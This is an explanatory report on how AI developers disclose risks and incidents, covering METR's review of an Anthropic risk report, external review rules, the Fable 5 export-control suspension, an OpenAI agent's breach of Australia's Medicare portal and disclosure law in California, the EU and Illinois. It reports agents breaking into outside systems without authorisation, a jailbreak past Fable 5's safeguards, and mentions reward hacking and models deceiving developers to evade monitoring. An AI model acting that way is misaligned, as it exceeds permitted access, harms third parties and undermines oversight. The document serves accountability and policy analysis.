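The lowest answer option was a bigger problem than the small error of miscounting one of the 16 replies. It read "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so employees who put the chance at 2% and at 45% would have ticked the same box, and even a unanimous result couldn't show that the risk was very low. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people enter any percentage. It also warned that contacting only the employees with worrying answers could bias the result, though it had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on employees.

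METR also objected to the argument itself. AI progress could speed up enormously if AI systems ran all the experiments and did all the engineering while people chose the research direction. Under Anthropic's argument, this would not count as the danger because the research would not be fully automated.

METR accepted the conclusion largely because of evidence from outside the report. It had its own test results for Opus 4.6, and the model had been in public use for months without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field. The evidence from public use exists only because Anthropic released the model, so METR's agreement in May doesn't show that Anthropic had enough evidence in February. Writing only that "METR agreed that the risk was very low" would be accurate but misleading.

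METR published two versions of the review. The original covers the report as it stood on 27 April, and the updated one assumes that Anthropic will correct the miscount. The updated version still lists four significant issues, all with the report's reasoning. Keeping both versions preserves a record of the original error, which readers would not see if the report were silently corrected. METR had also published two versions of its March review, because Anthropic was revising the report it covered.

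METR was unusually open about its working conditions, though its description of the process doesn't mention payment. It began its review on 6 March, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and shared a draft on 14 April. A non-disclosure agreement allowed Anthropic to remove sensitive information from the review or veto its publication, but Anthropic removed nothing. Anthropic let METR say publicly that it was reviewing the report, so outsiders would probably have noticed if no review had appeared. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but no general veto.

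The review appeared about ten weeks after the report. By then, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that the review doesn't cover.

### Anthropic's rules for external review

Anthropic's policy did not require it to commission METR's review of the February report. Version 3.4 of the policy requires an external review only if a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted".

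A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. It can do so in two ways:

- Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.
- AI progress has doubled in pace, or Anthropic expects it to, plausibly in large part because of automated research, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

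Anthropic illustrates the doubling with a field in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the pace, the field would make two years' progress in one, an 81-fold gain. In July, Anthropic clarified that a steady pace wouldn't count, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. Models could therefore do much of a company's research without triggering a compulsory review.

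A report is significantly redacted if the public version omits so much that readers can't meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions. Anthropic's chief executive, its board, the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of the policy) or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can decide that a report meets this definition. The Trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors. At least 200 employees must also receive the full report, and they can object if they think the public version hides too much.

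METR's review exposed a weakness in a rule based on redactions. METR found the miscounted answer through correspondence, and Anthropic had not asked it to comment on any specific redactions in that report. A company can publish a report in full and still keep the underlying data private. Outsiders then couldn't check the report, and Anthropic's rule would not require a review.

The Trust can close this gap by requesting a review of any risk report, in public or in private, a power it has had since version 3.2 took effect on 29 April 2026. It must also approve the reviewers, after Anthropic has consulted the board. Mowshowitz notes that the Trust had not requested a review of the August report, and writes that in its place he would at least request one next time.

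Anthropic's independence rules bar a reviewing organisation, the people who carry out the review and their superiors from having a financial interest in the company. The reviewers and their superiors also can't be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone at Anthropic. One example Anthropic gives of an unsuitable reviewer is a team whose revenue, reputation and success depend *entirely* on Anthropic and similar companies. A firm that earned most of its income from AI developers could still qualify. The rules don't require anyone to disclose fees.

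Reviewers would see almost everything. Anthropic may withhold text from them only to comply with the law or protect its legal rights, not merely because the text is sensitive. Reviewers must keep confidential information secret but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. METR had worse terms in the spring, when Anthropic could veto the whole review.

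The process is also weaker because, since July, Anthropic can divide a report among several reviewers, provided that at least one of them sees each part. This lets a biologist assess the biology, but the reviewers could all miss a problem that spans two sections. The missing filters for contractors were such a problem, since they involved both biological weapons and the company's management of outside workers.

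The other weakness is that the reviews come too late to inform the executives' original approval of a report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a report before it goes to the board and the Trust, and Anthropic has up to a week after that to send it to the reviewers. Anthropic then asks for their comments within 30 days. A critical review could still change the next decision. Anthropic says it will try to have future reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report.

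### Consulting the people a model affects

No current frontier card is confirmed to report consulting workers, civil society or affected communities. Cards sometimes mention customers, but mainly in testimonials.

The GPT-6 Astra card describes stricter rules for users under 18 on self-harm, eating disorders and romantic role-play, and reports on simulated conversations about mental health. Neither passage mentions asking teenagers, parents or patients what the rules should be. OpenAI did survey 14 outside experts to help set thresholds for its biology tests. It also tested Astra on conversations in which ChatGPT users had flagged factual errors, which provided useful data but didn't give those users a say in how the product should work.

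Anthropic also describes its outside advisers mostly by their expertise. Under its policy, the company will usually seek feedback on risk reports from "trusted external parties with relevant expertise". On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) invites comments from "the AI community and policymakers". Patients or call-centre workers could presumably comment too, but neither document describes a process for asking them.

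One reason to consult affected people is that they notice failures testers don't look for. Suppose a hospital uses a model to draft discharge letters. A tester who checks each sentence for accuracy might find no errors, while a ward nurse might notice that the letters rarely tell patients when to stop taking a drug.

Another reason is that some decisions have no technically correct answer. A stricter filter on conversations about self-harm would prevent some dangerous replies but also turn away some teenagers who wanted help. A developer can measure both effects, but the measurements don't determine how to balance them, and the choice affects teenagers and their parents.

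The main objection is that these passages would become public relations. The developer would write the summary and choose whom to invite, and a charity that relied on the developer's donations might soften its criticism. Readers could also mistake a group's name in the card for an endorsement. Even a sincere developer would struggle to consult groups properly before a secret launch, especially when it replaces its models every few weeks. Also, no single association can speak for all parents or all nurses.

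This is a good argument against printing a list of organisations with a paragraph of thanks, but a much weaker one against recording what each group asked for and what the developer did. If a parents' association asked for a warning after two hours of continuous use and the developer refused, the card could state the request and the reason for refusing. The association could then publicly confirm or dispute that account. Its right to publish is especially important because, unlike a tester, it has no scores that others could try to reproduce.

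Developers could consult outside groups on their rules for teenagers once or twice a year rather than before every launch, because those rules usually carry over from one model to the next. They could publish the full record of each consultation separately. Each system card could link to that record and list any changes to the rules since the last consultation.

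## Institutional responses and other events after release

Developers write a system card before most outside use of a model begins, so they can only predict in it how governments and customers might respond. For example, the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, three days after its release. A card published at launch couldn't have included the date of the order, the reason for it or the new filter that Anthropic added before the model became available again.

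When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it warned that it was probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. A customer who read that warning would have expected someone to find a weakness eventually, but would have had little reason to expect that one reported weakness could make the model unavailable for more than two weeks.

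In September, OpenAI said it wanted standards for sharing "misalignment incidents, not just misalignment properties of our models", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*. A developer can measure a property before release, such as how often a model attacks forbidden targets in a test. An incident affects a particular institution on a particular day, and the institution may take months to respond.

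### Ways to add later facts

| Format | What prompts it | What it usually adds | Drawback as a record of responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changelog | An error or a change in the card | Dated corrections | Usually covers the document, not outside events |
| Addendum | A new version or variant of the model | New test results | May never appear if the model stays the same |
| Periodic risk report | The calendar | A new assessment of several models | Can come months after the event |
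| Incident report | A particular event | What happened, the harm and the fix | May come out before institutions have responded |
| Threat report | Misuse that the developer has found | Cases of misuse by outsiders | Covers what users did, not what regulators did |

The card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, has a changelog with two dated entries. On 16 July, Anthropic added a footnote and fixed minor formatting errors. On 2 September, it corrected the results for a coding test, Claude Code Impossible Tasks. According to the entry, the correct numbers had already appeared on 5 August in the addendum for Claude Opus 4.1, so the two documents disagreed for four weeks.

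Later entries also correct or tidy the cards themselves. In the Claude Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic corrected a false statement about which part of a reasoning benchmark it had trained on. In the Opus 4.8 card, it changed "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget". These details matter to anyone comparing test scores, but none of the entries records an event in the outside world.

Without a changelog, a reader would have to compare whole documents to find what changed. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to such documents, found that 251 sentences in the Claude Sonnet 5 card changed between 8 and 14 July 2026. Many of the changes were to spacing, punctuation and page numbers, and the safety findings apparently stayed the same.

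Addenda can include more than corrections, but developers mostly use them for test results. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Opus 4.1 covers harmful requests, bias, misuse of the model as an agent, and reward hacking (gaming a test instead of doing the task). Periodic risk reports are better suited to reporting events after release because they revisit models already in use. Anthropic's August risk report discusses both the missing filters for contractors and the incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations.

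Incident reports can disclose problems sooner than system cards. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* appeared on 16 September 2026 with six reports on models' unexpected or concerning behaviour. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reports that the company admitted its earlier disclosures had been ad hoc. OpenAI had often waited to report several cases together, or had added them to the system card for a newer model, where customers of the older model would have had no obvious reason to look.

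Under the new framework, any employee can flag a case, and OpenAI's safety and alignment teams investigate it. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, but it set no fixed time for complex cases, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reports that the complex track is particularly for cases involving third parties, and that it would have included the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test.

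Threat reports cover deliberate misuse. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) describes Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, whose cases include a domestic surveillance system that monitored about 25 million SIM cards in Mali. Allison-Hope and Wallace argue that governments, investors and researchers make different decisions and can't all get what they need from one report. Wallace works for Partnership on AI, which has published its own disclosure recommendations and is one of Allison-Hope's clients, but the argument doesn't depend on their authority. A police analyst who wants details of a surveillance operation has little use for benchmark scores. Separate reports still need a common index.

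### Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, its launch partners included the bank JPMorganChase, which had already agreed to work with the company. A bank that uses a model to find flaws in its own software is taking a defensive measure.

SBS's *'Literally terrifying'* quotes a commentator who complained that Anthropic had given the model to no banks outside the United States, so Australian banks got no help in repairing their systems. This is one person's criticism and doesn't show what the banks or their regulators did. Anthropic could easily confirm or correct it by publishing which sectors and countries had access, and from when. SBS also says Anthropic restricted the model in May, but the company had limited access from the April announcement.

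On 2 June, the White House issued an executive order on AI innovation and security. The order set up a clearinghouse for agencies to share information about software vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, the company had worked closely with the government over the previous ten weeks as officials developed the approach behind the order. The work therefore began around 21 April, two weeks after the Mythos Preview announcement. It involved the Treasury, the Department of Commerce, two White House offices and national security agencies.

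Anthropic doesn't attribute the order to Mythos Preview. The dates fit, but officials could have been reacting to the whole field. A careful record would list the order as a response to this model only if the connection were stated in the order's text or by an official. Anthropic gave this account in a post about a different model, and the Mythos Preview card has no confirmed entry about any of these events.

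### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic received the export control order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. The order barred every foreign national from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

Anthropic published its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) the same day. Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. The company had seen a demonstration in which the model identified a few minor, known vulnerabilities. It supported the government's power to block unsafe models, but objected that this order didn't follow a transparent legal process.

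Anthropic gave a fuller account on 30 June. It said the government had acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. In one case, which Anthropic had not mentioned on 12 June, the model had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic said it tested eight other models, including its much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, the jailbreak gave attackers very little that they couldn't already get. But Anthropic was testing evidence against its own product, and a reader would want to see how Amazon or the government assessed the result.

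Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects risky requests, and reports that it blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding, so a programmer who returned to Fable 5 in July could run into refusals that the launch-day tests would not have predicted. The Fable 5 card has no confirmed entry for the suspension or the new classifier, although Anthropic had used the card's changelog on 11 June to record the end of the hidden safeguard against AI development.

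The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after it imposed them, and most users got Fable 5 back on 1 July. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, rounds the 18 days down to two weeks, while McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, counts 19 days. The accounts differ partly because access returned in stages. Some US organisations could use Mythos 5 again after the government approved it on 26 June, but customers on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds had to wait until after 1 July for Fable 5.

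Tech Jack Solutions' *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Remain Suspended Under US Export-Control Directive* (2026) corrects a more serious mistake, the publisher's earlier claim that Fable 5 had returned on 18 June with nationality checks. A company that believed it might have scheduled work for a model that was still offline.

Anthropic drew a wider lesson about jailbreaks, which is that governments have no agreed standard for when one is serious enough to act on. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it is drafting a scale with four criteria:

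- Capability gain: how much the jailbreak adds to what people can do with existing tools.
- Breadth: how many different kinds of attack it helps with.
- Ease of weaponisation: how much work it takes to turn the technique into an attack.
- Discoverability: how easily someone else could find or obtain the technique.

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion. A published score would help readers compare this suspension with a later one, especially if someone other than the developer assigned the score.

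### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI assigned an internal agent to research public spending on medicine. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs the public health insurance programme Medicare.

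OpenAI later explained that the model had found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without a password. The model read parts of the server's program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. The portal held aggregated figures on health care, and OpenAI found no evidence that the model had read patients' records. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that the agent "didn't accept no for an answer".

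| Date in Australia, 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
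| 24 September | Albanese announces it | 97 |
| 10 November | The government accepts all the recommendations of its review | 144 |
| 23 November | A minister releases almost 100 pages of emails and texts | 157 |

The breach took place on 18 June US time, the date many reports use. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports an 84-day delay before notification, apparently counted from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email. The difference is trivial here, but a record of events in several countries should state its time zone, particularly where a law sets a deadline in hours.

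OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay. It took almost two months to find the breach, in a review of billions of training and evaluation runs, and another four weeks to tell the agency, which it did by emailing an inbox for tips from the public. The government also lost time, since the prime minister's office didn't hear of the email until nine days after it was sent. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* adds that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had met Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about a week before the email.

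The Australian government then set up a task force and ordered a rapid review, which made 18 recommendations. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that the government plans to introduce legislation in 2027 that would make reporting such incidents mandatory and create a new regulator. A parliamentary committee questioned OpenAI. White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to members of parliament. The federal police opened no investigation, because nobody had formally reported a crime.

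OpenAI first disclosed the breach in an email to Services Australia, and the public learned of it from Albanese two weeks later. In between, on 16 September, OpenAI published its framework and the six incident reports, none of which covered the portal. There was a good reason not to announce the breach that day, because Services Australia had only just confirmed the vulnerability and an announcement could have drawn attackers to it, but this doesn't explain why four weeks passed before OpenAI told the agency.

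No OpenAI card has a confirmed entry about the breach, and it is hard to say which card should have one. An agent built for internal research is not released, so it has no card of its own. When OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra card on 3 September, it knew about the breach but had not yet told Services Australia. If the card had named the portal, the agency would have learned of the problem at the same time as everyone else. An event like this needs a company-wide record that also covers unreleased models.

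### Which responses belong in the record

An event belongs in a developer's log if an institution acted on a known date and there is evidence that it was reacting to a particular model or incident. The action should also affect who can use the model, what the developer has to do, or how others protect themselves.

| Event | Include? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry: a parliamentary committee questions OpenAI about the portal | Yes | An official body requires answers |
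| Restriction: the US government bars foreign nationals from Fable 5 | Yes | It changes who may use the model |
| Suspension: Anthropic turns the model off for everyone | Yes, with the order that led to it | The effect goes further than the order |
| Defensive measure: Services Australia secures its portal | Yes, once publication is safe | Other agencies may need to do the same |
| Major customer withdrawal: a hospital group drops a model after it gives wrong doses | Yes | Other hospitals may face the same fault |
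| Legal advice: a law firm warns its clients about relying on one model | No | The firm has given an opinion, and no client has yet acted |
| Press comment: a columnist calls the model reckless | No | No institution has acted |

The hospital group is a hypothetical case. The law firm is Steptoe. After the Fable 5 suspension, it advised against relying on a single AI tool for anything critical. If a large client then moved its work to another model, that decision could qualify.

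Customer withdrawals need the strictest inclusion rule, because customers also leave over prices or a change of management. A developer could include a withdrawal when the customer cites safety, security or reliability and is either a public body or one of the developer's largest customers.

Developers should leave out press comment because there is far too much of it, and a developer that chose a few articles would probably choose friendly ones. News reports of facts are useful, however, because journalists sometimes reveal an event before the developer does. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* describes how OpenAI publicly discussed its agents' unauthorised activity on a German wiki only after Reuters had reported it. After a report like that, the developer should check whether any institution has acted, and link to the institution's statement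 if there is one.

Entries also need to record how events ended. The entry "Suspended on 12 June" becomes misleading after a restoration on 1 July unless someone updates it, and the entry for an inquiry should eventually record whether it led to a penalty, a new rule or nothing. Anthropic's page for its Responsible Scaling Policy is a fair model for the format, since it dates each version and, for most of the recent ones, links to a marked-up copy that shows what changed.

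### Would a dated log answer the objections?

A developer might log only the events that make it look good, and OpenAI's handling of the German wiki gives some grounds for this concern. Fortune (2026) reports researchers' evidence that OpenAI employees probably knew about the activity and stopped it, although the company didn't disclose it at the time. OpenAI also set the terms of the outside review of the Hugging Face breach. The review covered roughly one week and excluded a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

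Links to institutions' own statements would make selective reporting easier to catch. If the Australian parliament publishes a hearing on the Medicare breach and OpenAI's log has no entry for it, readers can notice the omission. Links would also let readers check whether a paraphrase is too favourable. Anthropic reports that researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". The center's opinion carries weight because it is part of the Department of Commerce, which, according to McCann, ordered the suspension. A reader would want the center's own words, with any caveats. If it has published nothing, the entry should attribute the judgement to Anthropic.

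A log of institutional responses can't reveal an incident that no outside institution knows about. From mid-August until 10 September, only OpenAI knew what had happened to the portal, so there was no response to list. During that period, readers could not have told a complete log from one kept by a company with something to hide. Only a duty to notify the affected institution would have helped. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a law requiring this, and acknowledged that notification was currently up to them. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* notes that Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI had also reported incidents months late.

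Legal limits are a stronger objection to publishing immediately than to publishing at all. A court or regulator may forbid a company to discuss an inquiry, lawyers may fear that an entry will read as an admission, and an early notice could warn a suspect or reveal an unfixed flaw. In many cases, the company could still publish only the date and the type of response. If even that would do harm, it could add the entry later, with the dates of both the event and the entry. For the portal, readers would then see a late-September entry about a June breach and could ask what happened in between.

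This works less well for a secret inquiry whose end is never made public. An empty log might mean that no agency asked questions or that several asked confidentially. The developer should state at the top of the log that it may omit some responses for legal reasons, so that readers don't mistake a short list for evidence of a clean record.

The last objection, that regulators should publish this information themselves, is right about their own decisions. The emails and texts from Canberra contain facts that OpenAI could not have supplied, including how long its message went unread. But governments have their own reasons to withhold information. The minister released the documents two months after Albanese's announcement, in response to a request from Senator Fatima Payman. They show officials worrying that OpenAI would go public before the government was ready.

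Official records are also scattered. OpenAI said in September that it was working with dozens of regulatory agencies around the world. A hospital that wanted to know whether any of them had restricted a model would struggle to check dozens of websites in several languages. OpenAI is best placed to keep the index because it already knows which agencies have contacted it, though it should not write the findings itself.

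Every few months, a researcher could compare that index with the AI Incident Database, an independent registry, and ask OpenAI about any differences. The database already has an entry for the Medicare breach, with a date, a short description and links to several reports. It depends largely on what others have published, so it would miss a confidential inquiry, but its editors have less reason than OpenAI to leave out an embarrassing event.

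## What the law requires developers to disclose

California requires developers to publish some facts about a new model's purpose and risks. The European Union requires them to disclose more about distribution and use, but most of that information goes to regulators and downstream developers. Neither requires developers to publish their customers' names, how much a model is used, or how governments have responded to it.

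Three texts contain most of these duties. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, applies to developers of frontier models and took effect in January 2026. The EU's AI Act applies to companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to comply with the Act, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that companies may demonstrate compliance in other ways.

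In the table, "confidential" means the information goes to a regulator or downstream developers, and "none" means the text does not specifically require disclosure. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Cal OES is California's Office of Emergency Services.

| Item | California SB 53 | EU AI Act | EU Code of Practice (signatories only) |
|---|---|---|---|
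| Release routes | None | Confidential: authorities on request, and downstream developers | Confidential: the same recipients |
| Intended uses | Public | Confidential: authorities on request, and downstream developers | Confidential: the same recipients, plus a report to the AI Office |
| Customers | None | None | None |
| Usage volume | None | None | None |
| Government use | None | None | None |
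| Internal deployment | Confidential: risk summaries to Cal OES. Public: the developer's general approach | None | Confidential: the model's role in building or testing other models |
| Outside testers | Public: the extent of their involvement (large developers) | Confidential: outside attempts to break the model, where they take place | Confidential: testers' reports |
| Incidents | Confidential: critical safety incidents | Confidential: serious incidents | Confidential: the same, with deadlines |
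| Institutional responses | None | None | None |

The EU's AI Act doesn't require developers to report usage volume, which is odd because it treats a model's reach as a sign of risk. Annex XIII, which lists criteria for classing a model as a systemic risk, presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users there have access to it. But developers don't have to report that number routinely.

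California's law is also weak on government use. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. A developer that sold its model to a military command could omit the risks of the command's lawful operations from its risk assessment.

### What California makes public

SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including any later training. If a company uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and another 2 × 10²⁵ to refine it, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the law applies. The law does not cover a small model trained separately with fewer operations, however many people use it.

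Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or at the same time as it deploys a new model or a substantially modified one. The report must contain:

- the developer's website and a way for people to contact it
- the release date
- the languages and types of output that the model supports
- its intended uses
- any generally applicable restrictions or conditions on its use.

A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. It must also include summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its safety framework. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute materially to one incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or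 causes over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

A system card that includes this information satisfies the requirement. But the law requires much less than the cards already contain, and a developer could probably fit the basic items on one page. The developer could describe the intended uses as "writing, coding and research", from which a hospital would learn very little. The item on outside evaluators doesn't require their names, the version they tested, their fees or their disagreements with the company.

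The rule on timing is more demanding. It has no exception for experimental releases, which is the reason Google gave for publishing the Gemini 2.5 Pro card late. OpenAI argued that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, but that would now depend on how much computing was used to train it, not on the company's label.

SB 53 also defines "deploy", which Anthropic's own policy does not. A developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, unless the primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Access for contractors who rate answers would normally fall under this exception. Access for partners who used Mythos Preview to repair their own software before Anthropic published the April card probably would not, unless it was mainly to evaluate the model. If the model met the compute threshold and the early access counted as deployment, the required facts were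 due when the first partner got access, even without a general public release.

Developers may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must keep the full text for five years and describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. These descriptions help readers tell a redaction from an omission, which they often cannot do when a company publishes a document voluntarily.

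The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. An honest mistake can therefore still break the law if it was unreasonable. A large developer must also follow the safety framework it publishes under SB 53, so a promise in that framework becomes a legal duty.

SB 53 sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, and only California's attorney general can sue for it. According to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), legislators reduced the maximum from $10 million. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.01% of a year's sales. The penalty applies only to large developers, so a start-up with billions in investment but little revenue must publish the basic report but faces no civil penalty under SB 53 if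 it doesn't.

### Internal use and incidents in California

A large developer must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its frontier models. It must do this every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule and informs the office in writing. The duty also covers unreleased models, so it would apply to Anthropic's Model 2 if that system passed the compute threshold.

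SB 53 doesn't specify what these summaries should contain, though the questions from Charnock and colleagues could fill that gap. The word "any" also means that a developer that assesses very little may have little to summarize. Its public framework must still describe how it assesses and manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model will get around oversight.

The internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law, and Cal OES must restrict them to staff who need to see them. The attorney general and Cal OES may pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but the law does not expressly allow them to pass on the summaries. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have made the assessments public.

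The legislature justifies secrecy on the grounds that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a good reason to withhold a description of how a model could fool its monitors, but a poor one to withhold the date of each summary and the number of models it covers. Publishing those details would at least let outsiders check that a company is filing its summaries.

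The duty to report incidents applies to all frontier developers, and four kinds of event qualify:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

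The developer must report such an event to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the event poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must inform an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also submit reports. From 2027, Cal OES will send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised, combined information. This would show readers roughly how often incidents occur, but not which company or model was involved.

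Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) calls this a high bar. The fourth category doesn't require an injury, but the bar still excludes events that most people would expect a company to report. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model's weights and nobody was harmed, the theft would not qualify under the first category.

The Medicare breach doesn't fit the list well either. Published accounts mention no injury. The fourth category concerns deception of the developer, but the agent got past the controls on an Australian government server. Even if the breach had qualified, OpenAI would have had to report it to California, not to Services Australia. The deadline would have been 27 August at the latest, 15 days after OpenAI's security team documented the breach and two weeks before the company emailed the Australian agency.

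### Three kinds of EU documentation

Article 53 of the AI Act divides a model's documentation by audience. Annex XI lists the technical information that a developer must keep and give to the AI Office or national authorities on request. Annex XII lists what the developer must give to companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems. Both lists include the model's intended tasks, its acceptable use policy, its release date and its methods of distribution. Annex XI also covers the computing power and energy used in training.

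The EU AI Act requires developers to publish "a sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used in training, according to a Commission explanation quoted in Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Act does not require them to publish the rest of the documentation.

A vendor that builds triage software on a model can therefore expect the Annex XII information. A hospital that buys the software has no such right under Article 53, though it could ask for the information in its contract with the vendor. Developers of open models don't have to prepare either file unless the model poses a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm tied to the most advanced capabilities.

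The Code of Practice provides a template for these files, the Model Documentation Form. The law firm AKD's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists the three related commitments: to keep the documentation up to date, to provide relevant information, and to protect the quality, integrity and security of the record. The Form marks which entries are for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream developers. Its purpose is to document the model, and it has entries for distribution channels and intended uses but none for a list of customers or a monthly count of requests.

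The most capable models also need a Safety and Security model report. The Act presumes a systemic risk when training uses more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore fall under the EU's stricter rules but not under SB 53. Even so, the experts who chaired the drafting of this part of the Code expected it to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

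The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) treats risk assessment as continuing throughout a model's life. Signatories give the AI Office a model report when they put a model on the EU market, and update it later. Under Measure 7.1, the report describes how the model has been used and is expected to be used, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. It also describes the available versions of the model and how their safeguards differ, so it would cover a pair such as Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

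Of the provisions in these texts, Measure 7.1 comes closest to requiring developers to describe their deployment footprint. Because it covers past use, it could capture facts that a developer didn't know at release. But it leaves the level of detail largely to the developer, so one company might report that a quarter of its requests come from banks and hospitals, while another writes that customers use the model for coding and office work.

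Outsiders may see neither answer, because signatories agree to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. The AI Office could still inform the public by asking every developer for the same breakdown of use and publishing combined figures.

The Act also requires developers of these models to report serious incidents to the AI Office. The Code sets deadlines for the first report that range from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. The limit is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, which can include the theft of weights. A signatory might therefore have to report stolen weights to the AI Office without having to report them to California.

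### What Illinois and New York add

Illinois will be the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers. Its law, SB 315, largely follows California's. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the annual audits begin on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The auditor examines whether the developer has complied with the law and whether its internal compliance controls work.

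The auditors will see more than the public does. The law firm Wilson Sonsini says developers must give them all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* says auditors must have expertise in frontier-model safety and no financial conflicts. It also says a summary of the findings and a redacted audit report must be published within 30 days.

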